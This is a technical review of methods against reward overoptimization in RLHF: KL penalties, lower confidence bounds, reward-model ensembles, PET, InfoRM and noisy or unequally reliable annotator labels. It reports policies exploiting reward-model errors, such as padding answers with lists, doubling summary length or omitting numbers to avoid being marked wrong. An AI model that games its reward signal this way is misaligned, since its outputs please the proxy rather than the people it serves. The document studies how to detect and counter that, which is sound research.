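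But their theorem requires the labelled pairs to provide information in every direction of parameter space, meaning that a matrix built from $n$ gradients must have no zero eigenvalue. This matrix has rank at most $n$, so the condition fails for any network with more parameters than labels, including reward models based on language models, which have billions of parameters.

In practice, developers can still subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the estimated reward, but estimate the uncertainty with a method that needs less computation, such as an ensemble, and tune the multiple by experiment. The formal guarantee then no longer applies, but the selection effect remains, and penalizing uncertain estimates more than certain ones still helps to counter it.

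### Whether the KL penalty is enough

Standard training already keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues themselves describe the regularization in InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI language model, as a way to stay where the data provide coverage. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that with a KL penalty, a system can train on the estimated reward as it is, which they call greedy sampling.

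Their proof starts from the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\frac{e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

and both the numerator and $Z$ lie between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. The ratio therefore lies between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ for every reward function that the system could learn. If the labels cover the reference policy, they also cover every policy that training could produce, and the last bracket stays small without a lower bound.

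The penalty also makes small errors cheaper. Under the regularized objective, a policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the optimum $\pi^*$ by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. For two similar policies this divergence grows with the square of the difference between their rewards, so halving the reward error cuts the loss to about a quarter. Wu and colleagues use a bound of this kind to show that the system comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum once the number of labels reaches

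$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\;C_{\mathrm{ref}}\;\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ measures how well the labelled pairs cover pairs drawn from the reference policy. $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 1 if the labelled responses are sampled from that policy. The requirement grows as $1/\epsilon$ rather than $1/\epsilon^2$. An earlier method achieved the same order with pessimism, but Wu and colleagues point out that greedy sampling needs much less computation because it doesn't construct a confidence bound.

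This result applies to the objective that developers optimize, but the factor in front of $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is manageable only when the KL penalty is strong. The factor is about 120 at $\beta=1$ and about 79 billion at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=1$, however, no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The assumption that rewards differ by at most 1 is also restrictive, because it means that no response beats another more than 73% of the time. If gaps can reach 3, the exponent $2/\beta$ becomes $6/\beta$. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the exponential factor and leave open whether it is necessary.

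Their guarantee also counts the KL penalty as part of the goal. In terms of true reward alone, it implies that for any comparison policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\epsilon.$$

The middle term does not shrink with more labels. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a probability of 1 in 100 under the reference policy. A policy that always gives this response has a divergence of $\log100=4.6$, so the middle term falls below 0.1 only if $\beta\le0.022$. That makes $e^{2/\beta}$ at least $10^{40}$. Greedy sampling may still work there, since the theorem gives only a sufficient number of labels. But if the KL penalty is there only to cope with errors in the reward model, the theorem guarantees little about the reward itself.

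The main simulations compare greedy sampling with optimism in online learning, so they do not test the offline claim. They use six possible actions, linear models and $\beta=1$. The two methods performed very similarly, but greedy sampling accumulated slightly more loss over time.

Another difficulty, as the original example shows, is that KL divergence does not depend on how many labels a response has. Suppose the reference policy gives all three answers equally often, A's estimate is correct, and B's true reward is one standard error below or above its estimate.

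| Rule | Share of A, B and C | Average reward if B is worth −0.06 | Average reward if B is worth 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 0%, 100%, 0% | −0.06 | 2.25 |
| Highest lower bound | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Estimates with KL penalty, β = 1 | 40%, 45%, 15% | 0.38 | 1.41 |
| Estimates with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 26%, 74%, 0% | 0.22 | 1.92 |
| Lower bounds with KL penalty, β = 1 | 53%, 23%, 24% | 0.51 | 1.04 |

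The KL penalty limits the damage only by spreading the policy over several answers. Using the lower bound yields a reward of 0.99 in both cases but forgoes 1.26 if B is good. The last row shows that developers can combine the penalty with the lower bound.

KL divergence is a better proxy for uncertainty when the labelled responses come from the reference policy than when they come from an older model or from deliberately chosen queries. With labels from the reference policy, the responses it produces often are also the ones annotators have seen most. The KL penalty also did not help in the experiments by Gao and colleagues described earlier.

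Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, have the opposite complaint, that penalties on the probability of each token restrict the policy too much. They propose penalizing distance in the reward model's internal representation instead. If $h$ is the representation of a response, and $\mu$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of the representations of the reference policy's responses, the distance is

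$$\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model consistently appeared as outliers by this measure.

Miao and colleagues claim that their penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that representation. The formula has the same form as the coverage factor of Zhu and colleagues, with $\mu$ as the baseline. For a single prompt, if both responses in each labelled pair are independent samples from the reference policy, the covariance of their differences is $2S$, and the two measures agree up to a constant. If the labelled pairs come from another source, a response can be close to the reference policy's usual output and still have no labels that support its estimated reward.

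## Making neural reward models conservative

Developers cannot exactly compute the theory's set of plausible reward functions for a neural reward model, so they need a substitute measure of uncertainty and a rule for lowering the reward based on it. The methods differ most in what they treat as uncertain, which also largely determines how they fail.

### Combining several reward models

The most common substitute is an ensemble of $K$ reward models. Developers score each response with all of them and combine the scores $R_1,\dots,R_K$ by one of three rules:

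$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1K\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\min}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1K\sum_i(R_i-R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

The mean averages out errors that the models make independently, but it does not penalize disagreement. The minimum uses the lowest score. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance, and some researchers subtract the standard deviation instead.

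Suppose five models score answers A and B relative to C, with spreads that match the standard errors in the original example.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| B | −0.4, 0.1, 1.1, 2.1, 2.6 | 1.10 | −0.40 | 0.45 |

The mean still puts B first, and the other two rules put A first. Any $\lambda$ above 0.08 would be enough.

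Taking the minimum score requires no constant to tune, but it becomes more conservative as the ensemble grows. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. The variance penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, so a $\lambda$ that suits one set of reward models may be far too large for another.

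Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the reward for each prompt, so each model in an ensemble may learn a different one. If one model scores all responses to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the minimum always returns that model's scores, and the ensemble works like a single model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. Measuring every score relative to a common baseline response, as the table does with C, would also work.

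It is less clear that disagreement between the models measures the uncertainty in their reward estimates. Developers usually train all the models on the same labels and change only the random seed. In the three-answer example, this would produce no disagreement, because the likelihood has a single peak and every model trained to convergence would estimate B's reward as 1.10, even though the standard error is 1.15. Neural networks do disagree, because training from different starting points leads to different functions, especially where the labels do little to constrain them. But the amount of disagreement depends on the training procedure as well as on the number of labels. Training each model on a different random resample of the labels measures sampling error more directly, and *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) builds its ensemble of three reward models this way.

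### Two experiments with different conclusions

The first study of ensembles against overoptimization in language models, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), had encouraging results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, replacing the annotator with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. They trained ensembles of five proxy models, most with 44 million parameters, on 46,000 prompts. People often disagree about which response is better, so the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random in one version of the data.

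Best-of-$n$ sampling with $n$ up to 12,500 showed no overoptimization when it used the ensemble's minimum reward or a variance penalty, whether or not labels were flipped. Using the ensemble's mean reward led to overoptimization when labels were flipped. The ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with flipped labels.

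Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. With PPO, the two conservative rules reduced it but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. During training on noisy labels, the variance among the five models' rewards rose about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses that some of the models scored too highly.

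Eisenstein and colleagues came to a more cautious view. They used human preference data for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The third task was to write news summaries that are consistent with the article. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, which they could combine into ensembles whose members shared the same pretrained model or came from different ones.

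The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the best responses. When choosing the best of 16 Reddit summaries, two of the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% if they did not. The disagreement grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

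An ensemble can only correct errors that its members do not share, so pretraining the members separately should help, and it did. The largest reward models tested chose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post. The table shows how often a still larger reward model preferred that summary to an ordinary one from the starting policy.

| Reward model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
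|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | | | |
| Five models, shared pretraining | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Five models, separate pretraining | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |

The choice of rule mattered less than the source of the variety. The plain mean did best here, except with the smallest reward models, where the conservative rules did slightly better.

Ensembles did not stop overoptimization under reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models (220 million parameters), reducing the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the evaluator's score for Reddit summaries from −0.40 to −1.78 when training used single models, and from −0.37 to −0.82 when it used the mean of five separately pretrained models.

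The two studies also differ in their label errors. Random flips do not favour any kind of response, so they do not push the models towards overrating the same kind. But human preference data can contain patterns that every model learns.

### Errors that all the models share

Write model $i$'s score for a response as

$$R_i(y)=r^*(y)+b(y)+e_i(y),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error common to all the models, and $e_i$ is that model's own error. Subtracting the ensemble's mean gives

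$$R_i(y)-R_{\text{mean}}(y)=e_i(y)-\bar e(y).$$

The shared error $b$ cancels in the differences between models, so no function of their disagreement can detect it. It also raises the mean and the minimum by $b$. Adding more models of the same kind improves the estimate of the spread of $e_i$ but gives no information about $b$.

Suppose a fifth answer, E, is padded with headings and lists. People would rate it 1 point below C, but all five models have learned to score this format highly and give E 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1. Its minimum is 1.9 and its variance is 0.004, so E wins by a wide margin under all three rules.

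Eisenstein and colleagues saw this in their experiments. About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data contained a list, whether they were preferred or rejected. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, the share rose to about half. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the reward was factual consistency, news summaries became short and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims is rarely wrong.

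They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extend a pattern, such as a preference for length, in the same direction.

### Replacing the score with a distribution

The ensemble rules began as heuristics, and Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that they follow from one formula. Instead of a single score, each response has a probability distribution $p(r)$ over its possible rewards. An imagined adversary may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$ but pays for the change in KL divergence. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

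$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

The constant $\tau$ is the robustness temperature. When it is high, changes are expensive and $Q$ stays close to $p$.

The solution uses the same algebra as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the sign reversed. Let $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\tau}/Z$, where $Z=\mathbb E_p[e^{-r/\tau}]$. Substituting $r=\tau\log\big(p(r)/Q^*(r)\big)-\tau\log Z$ turns the expression in braces into

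$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\tau\log Z.$$

The divergence is smallest, at zero, when $Q=Q^*$, so

$$\tilde r=-\tau\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $Q^*$ is also normal, with the same variance and a mean of $\mu-\sigma^2/\tau$. The divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, which here is $\sigma^2/(2\tau^2)$. Multiplying by $\tau$ adds back $\sigma^2/(2\tau)$, and

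$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}.$$

This is the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\tau)$. As $\tau$ goes to infinity, the penalty vanishes, leaving the mean. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each of the $K$ scores equal probability. As $\tau$ approaches zero, $Q^*$ then concentrates on the lowest score, so the exact formula becomes the minimum. All three rules therefore come from the same calculation, with different temperatures or a different assumed shape for $p$.

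| Robustness temperature | A, exact formula | A, normal formula | B, exact formula | B, normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.74 | −0.24 | −5.40 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.70 | no lower limit | −0.40 | no lower limit |

The two formulas agree at high temperatures but diverge at low ones. At $\tau=0.1$ the normal formula gives B a reward of −5.40, although no model in the ensemble scored it below −0.40. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the normal formula as a default, because a small ensemble provides too little information about the distribution's shape. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. Their advice is reasonable if the temperature is high compared with the spread of the scores.

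They also set $\tau$ equal to $\beta$, the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, and present the result as a principled value for $\lambda$ that needs no tuning. But they acknowledge that the two constants serve different purposes and that they set them equal for simplicity. A developer who lowers $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 to let the policy move further would also raise the variance penalty tenfold.

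At $\tau=1$, this rule lowers B by 0.57 of B's standard deviation and A by 0.11 of A's, whereas a lower confidence bound would subtract the same number of standard deviations from each. The penalty therefore doesn't correspond to a single confidence level.

The same paper derives a formula with the opposite sign from a Bayesian starting point. Here a response counts as "optimal" with probability $e^{r/\beta}$, after a shift that keeps rewards at or below zero. Averaging that probability over the uncertain reward gives

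$$\tilde r=\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

which is $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ in the normal case. Uncertainty now raises the reward, and with $\beta=1$ B's lead over A grows from 0.10 to 0.72. The exponential causes this, because a high possible reward adds far more to the average than an equally distant low one takes away.

Bayesian averaging does not always give a bonus, however. The usual KL-regularized objective is linear in the reward, so its average over $p$ uses only the mean reward and adds no bonus or penalty. Averaging the objective, averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ and guarding against an adversary therefore give three different answers from the same distribution. Developers have to choose among them based on what they want, because the choice can't be determined from the labels.

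The paper contains no experiments, and how well the formula works depends on the distribution used in it. That distribution can come from an ensemble or from a Bayesian last layer, which keeps the network's features fixed and computes a normal posterior for the final weights. A Bayesian last layer needs only one network, but it misses any uncertainty about the features, a limitation that Shen and colleagues noted in the context of choosing queries.

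### Penalizing movement towards uncertain responses

Developers can also leave the reward alone and let the uncertainty control how far the policy may move. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. The paper's remedy is to weight the KL penalty for each response by the variance $\sigma^2$ of its reward:

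$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\hat r(y)-c\,\sigma^2(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

This penalty for raising a response's probability grows with the uncertainty about its reward. The ordinary KL penalty does not depend on that uncertainty, which was the problem with A and B.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that a closely related method is less likely to end up worse than the reference policy. Their proof replaces the KL penalty with a limit on squared changes in probability, weighted by variance in the new method and unweighted in the ordinary one. The reason is easiest to see if we ignore the limits on what probabilities can be. The ordinary method then changes each response's probability in proportion to $\hat r_i$, and the weighted method in proportion to $\hat r_i/\sigma_i^2$. If the estimates are independent and normal around the true rewards $r_i$, the chances of a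 loss are

$$P_{\text{ordinary}}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sum_i r_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2r_i^2}}\right),\qquad P_{\text{weighted}}=\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2/\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the second is never larger than the first, and the two are equal when all the variances are. The result concerns only the risk of a loss. The weighted method may also gain less when the estimates happen to be accurate.

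They also give an exact solution for the objective above, in which the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/(c\sigma^2)}$, and compare it to the ratio of return to risk in finance. This formula cannot be right in general, because it depends on where the rewards have their zero point. With $c=1$ and the ensemble's scores, A's exponent is 19.2 and B's is 0.8. After subtracting 2 from every reward, which changes nothing about the problem, A's exponent is −19.2 and B's is −0.7, so the preference reverses. Setting the derivative to zero gives

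$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(y)-\nu}{c\,\sigma^2(y)}-1\Big),$$

where $\nu$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The term with $\nu$ varies with $\sigma^2$, so it does not cancel as an ordinary normalizing constant would. For extremely uncertain responses, the exponent approaches −1, and the policy gives them about 37% of their reference probability whatever their estimated reward. The experiments optimize the objective directly with PPO, so they don't depend on the mistaken formula.

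For each of seven combinations of language model and reward source, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with the weighted penalty and 80 with the ordinary one. Average rewards were statistically indistinguishable, but results varied less between runs with the weighted penalty. For GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, the share of runs that ended below the reference policy fell from 29% to 5%. The effect was weakest for Mistral-7B, where the share fell from 48% to 41%.

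Only the GPT-2 experiment used a separate, larger reward model as the true reward. In the other six, a language model gave an interval for each score, the training reward was a random draw from that interval, and the true reward was the interval's midpoint. The errors averaged zero by construction, so these six experiments excluded shared errors like those that make ensembles fail.

The weighting may also have changed the overall strength of the penalty. An interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, and the published algorithm multiplies the penalty, whose ordinary coefficient is 1, by this variance. Some of the reduced variation could therefore come from staying closer to the reference policy. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show whether it does.

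### Training a reward model against best-of-n sampling

The methods described so far need an uncertainty estimate for each response. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposes pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), which does not need one. PET searches for high scores that the labels do not support and lowers them.

The process has three steps. First, developers fit an ordinary reward model to the comparisons. Next, they fine-tune it on the objective

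$$\min_r\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]+w\,\mathcal L(r),$$

where $\mathcal L(r)$ is the prediction loss on the labelled comparisons and $w$ is its weight. The policy seeks a high score relative to the reference policy, and the reward model is trained to make that relative score low while still predicting the labels. In the last step, developers train a policy on the resulting reward.

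Problems of this kind are often unstable because the policy has to adapt to a changing reward. Xu and colleagues avoid this by limiting the inner maximization to best-of-$n$ policies, which differ only in the reward function that ranks the samples. If the current reward is $r$, the best of these policies ranks with $r$, since no other selection from the same $n$ samples can have a higher $r$, so the inner problem needs no training. At each step, the system samples responses, finds the one with the highest score, and updates the reward model to lower that score relative to the score of a reference response while still fitting the labels.

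In the three-answer example, suppose that the reference policy always gives C, that $n$ is large, and that $w=1$ multiplies the summed loss. B has the highest score at first, so PET lowers it, which raises the loss only slightly because B has just four labels. Once B reaches A's level, lowering B alone no longer helps, because the policy would switch to A. Both scores then fall together until any further small decrease would raise the loss by as much as it lowers the policy's score. At that point $104\,\sigma(r)=76-1$, which gives $r=0.95$ for both answers.

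A and B end with the same score, 0.95, but the policy that balances the game picks A 88% of the time and B 12%. These shares are the slopes of the two answers' losses at that score, and A's loss is steeper because it is based on 100 labels. PET lowers a score only as far as the competition between policies requires, so B's score falls only from 1.10 to 0.95. PET therefore does not produce a lower confidence bound for each answer.

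Xu and colleagues prove that the best-of-$n$ policy selected with the fine-tuned reward does nearly as well as any other best-of-$n$ policy that the labels cover. The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. They assume the model can represent the true reward.

They tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1 billion parameters. With $n=64$, the win rate against human summaries rose from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model to 39.2% after PET. The gain was 9.8 percentage points at $n=16$ and 2.6 points at $n=128$.

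### Whether PET removes the need for a KL penalty

Xu and colleagues also claim that a policy can maximize PET's reward without a KL penalty. They tested this by training policies with PPO on both reward models.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| After PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

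Without the penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed to a win rate of 7.2%, while the policy trained on PET's reward reached 40.8%. This result is good evidence that PET removed the errors that caused the collapse. It also shows that a policy can move very far from its starting point and still write acceptable summaries.

But 40.8% is hardly better than the 40.2% achieved with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. Even with 5,000 independent judgements of each policy, that difference would be less than one standard error. The experiment therefore supports PET as an alternative to the penalty on this task, but gives only weak evidence that PET is better. In direct comparisons with six other policies, the PET policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time.

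The theorem does not cover the free PPO policy either. A best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of at most $\log64-\tfrac{63}{64}=3.2$ from the model it samples from. During fine-tuning, PET corrects only errors that can show up in 64 samples, but the PPO policy ended at a divergence of 114. The policy still did well, but this is an empirical finding from one dataset and one small model.

All the summarization results also depend on the judgments of a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, rather than people. This model may share some of the reward models' biases, such as toward a certain length or style. In the other test, on film reviews, the judge and the labels match because the same classifier supplied both. The PET policy scored 98.3% there, against 95.0% for DPO, the best of the alternatives. But because the test treats the classifier's output as the truth, it can't reveal errors that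 come from the labels.

### Limiting what the reward model can learn

Miao and colleagues, whose penalty on distance in the reward model's internal representation has the form of a coverage factor, also change how the reward model learns that representation. Their InfoRM is based on the information bottleneck, a method that keeps only as much information about the input as is useful for predicting the label. An encoder turns each response into a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$ in every dimension. The model draws a representation $s$ from that distribution and computes the reward $g(s)$. For each labelled pair, training maximizes

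$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big)-\eta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(m_y,v_y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry likelihood. The second penalizes information about the response in the representation. In one dimension the penalty is $\tfrac12(m^2+v-1-\log v)$, which is zero when $m=0$ and $v=1$, where the representation contains no information about the response. Reducing $v$ to 0.01 raises the penalty to at least 1.8 nats. A feature therefore remains only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty it adds.

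This removes details that have no bearing on the labels, but it does not remove a misleading feature that predicts them. If annotators usually chose the longer response, length helps predict the labels and takes little information to encode, so the bottleneck is likely to keep it.

GPT-4 judged the main comparisons. On helpfulness prompts with Llama2-7B, policies trained on InfoRM without a penalty beat policies trained on the three kinds of ensemble in 44% to 49% of cases, lost in 15% to 18%, and tied in the rest. However, the ensemble policies appear to have been trained without a KL penalty, and Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles need a small one with PPO.

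On harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM alone lost to an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty more often than it won (38% lost, 30% won). With the distance penalty added, InfoRM won 34% of comparisons and lost 27%. When InfoRM was the reward in both cases, the distance penalty clearly beat the KL penalty on helpfulness (51% won, 17% lost), but only narrowly on harmlessness (32% won, 28% lost).

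The distance penalty matches the theory of pessimism most closely when the labelled responses come from the reference policy, but in these experiments they did not. The reference policies were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, while the labelled comparisons came from Anthropic's data.

Developers can also use the distance as a warning signal during training. If the reference policy's representations follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, and they can flag any response at a distance that the reference policy's responses would reach less than 1% of the time. A rising share of flagged responses suggests that the policy has begun to exploit the reward. Miao and colleagues found this pattern in InfoRM's representation but not in an ordinary reward model's. GPT-4 judged which responses exploited the reward, so the results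 would leave out any exploitation that GPT-4 missed.

### Costs and weaknesses compared

| Method | Extra cost | What it treats as uncertain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, shared pretraining | Several reward models to train and run | Scores that change with the random seed | Errors from the shared pretraining and labels |
| Ensemble, separate pretraining | The same, plus a pretraining run for each model | Scores that also change with pretraining | Errors from the shared labels |
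| Bayesian last layer with the normal formula | One matrix calculation per response | The weights of the last layer | Qualities missing from the features |
| Variance-weighted KL penalty | Whatever the variance estimate costs | Responses with a high variance | Assumes independent errors that average zero |
| PET | Many samples per prompt during fine-tuning | High scores that the labels do not support | Errors that best-of-$n$ sampling does not reach |
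| InfoRM with the distance penalty | An encoder and a covariance matrix | Responses unlike the reference policy's | Misleading features that predict the labels |

Much of the later work on ensembles aims to reduce the memory and computation they need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several ways to do this. The models can share one network and differ only in their final layers or in small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters). A study that compared these two options found LoRA more effective against reward hacking. Averaging the parameters of several reward models takes even less computation to run, but it produces a single model, so there is no disagreement between models left to measure. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues that even LoRA ensembles take extra memory and computation, and looks for an uncertainty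 estimate that developers can add to any trained reward model.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a separate function to estimate uncertainty, subtracts a multiple of this estimate from the reward, and uses the result for best-of-$n$ sampling. It trains this function only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tests it on harder mathematics and unrelated reasoning tasks. This test is useful because an uncertainty estimate has to work on responses unlike those it was trained on. Methods without a separate reward model can use the same ideas. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum rule to an ensemble of implicit rewards.

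The published results do not support an overall ranking of these methods, because Xu and colleagues did not compare PET with an ensemble, Banerjee and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary PPO, and the studies used different judges and datasets. An ensemble of five small reward models takes little compute compared with a large policy, but most developers lack the resources to pretrain five large ones.

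Training a policy conservatively on fixed data may also fail to protect later online training. *Pessimism's Paradox* reports that more conservatively trained policies can exploit the reward more once they learn online, because their new responses fall outside the reward model's training data.

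## When the feedback itself is biased

A lower confidence bound assumes that the labels follow the chosen preference model. Labels can depart from that model in several ways, and neither collecting more labels nor estimating rewards more conservatively fixes all of them.

| Fault | Do more labels help? | Does a lower confidence bound help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Yes, but it takes more of them | Yes |
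| Annotators of differing reliability | Yes, best if the model accounts for who answered | Yes, if careless labels count for less |
| A bias that annotators share | No | No |
| Distortion from the choice of pairs | Only if the preference model is correct | Only if the interval allows for how the system chose the pairs |

### Random mistakes

Suppose annotators give the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the pair. If they would otherwise prefer the first response with probability $p$, the labels favour it with probability

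$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a true win rate of 73% for A against C appears as 68%, and A's estimated reward falls from 0.99 to 0.77. The better answer still wins most comparisons as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, so more labels will identify it, and a lower confidence bound stops the system from relying on an early lead. For an evenly matched pair, measuring $p$ as precisely as with error-free labels takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate and 4 times at the 25% that Coste and colleagues used.

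Labeling mistakes also shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. A gap of 1 appears as 0.78, while a gap of 3 appears as 1.83. Several losses are designed to make training robust to wrong labels. Let $m$ be the fitted reward of the preferred response minus that of the other (for DPO, the difference in implicit reward), and let $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ be the usual loss.

| Loss | What training minimizes | What it assumes |
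|---|---|---|
| Flip model | $-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$ | A known error rate, the same for every pair |
| Corrected loss | $\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)\big]/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | The same, with an error rate below one half |
| Label smoothing | $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$ | No label deserves complete trust |
| Distributionally robust | The highest loss over all datasets close to the observed one | The clean data lie within the chosen distance |
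| Doubly robust | A loss that combines a preference model with a model of the reference policy | At least one of the two models is correct |

If clean labels flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the corrected loss still averages exactly $\ell(m)$, because the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel. Label smoothing limits the gap that training can produce for a pair whose labels all agree, to $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.2$ when $\varepsilon=0.1$, but it does not recover the clean reward. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the distributionally robust and doubly robust versions, developed for training a policy directly on preferences.

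### Annotators of differing reliability

Some annotators read both responses closely and others click through. The usual way to model this is a rationality parameter $\alpha_j$ for annotator $j$, which multiplies the log-odds:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,j)=\sigma\big(\alpha_j\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big).$$

With $\alpha_j=1$ this is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward gap is 1, an annotator with $\alpha_j=2$ picks the better response 88% of the time, one with $\alpha_j=0.5$ picks it 62% of the time, and one with $\alpha_j=0$ guesses. A negative value means the annotator tends to pick the worse response.

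Each label contributes $\alpha_j^2\,p(1-p)$ to the Fisher information about the reward gap. On a near-tie, one label from an annotator with $\alpha_j=2$ therefore gives as much information as 16 from an annotator with $\alpha_j=0.5$. When the gap is large, the less reliable annotator can be more informative. At a reward gap of 3, an annotator with $\alpha_j=1$ provides more than four times as much information as one with $\alpha_j=2$, because the latter almost never picks the worse response and so reveals little about the size of the gap. For this reason, some optimal designs choose the annotator as well as the pair.

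Ignoring differences in annotator reliability shrinks the estimated reward gaps between responses, much as random mistakes do. The damage is greater if reliability varies by topic. If careless annotators label most of the medical prompts, the reward model will score medical answers as nearly equal in quality.

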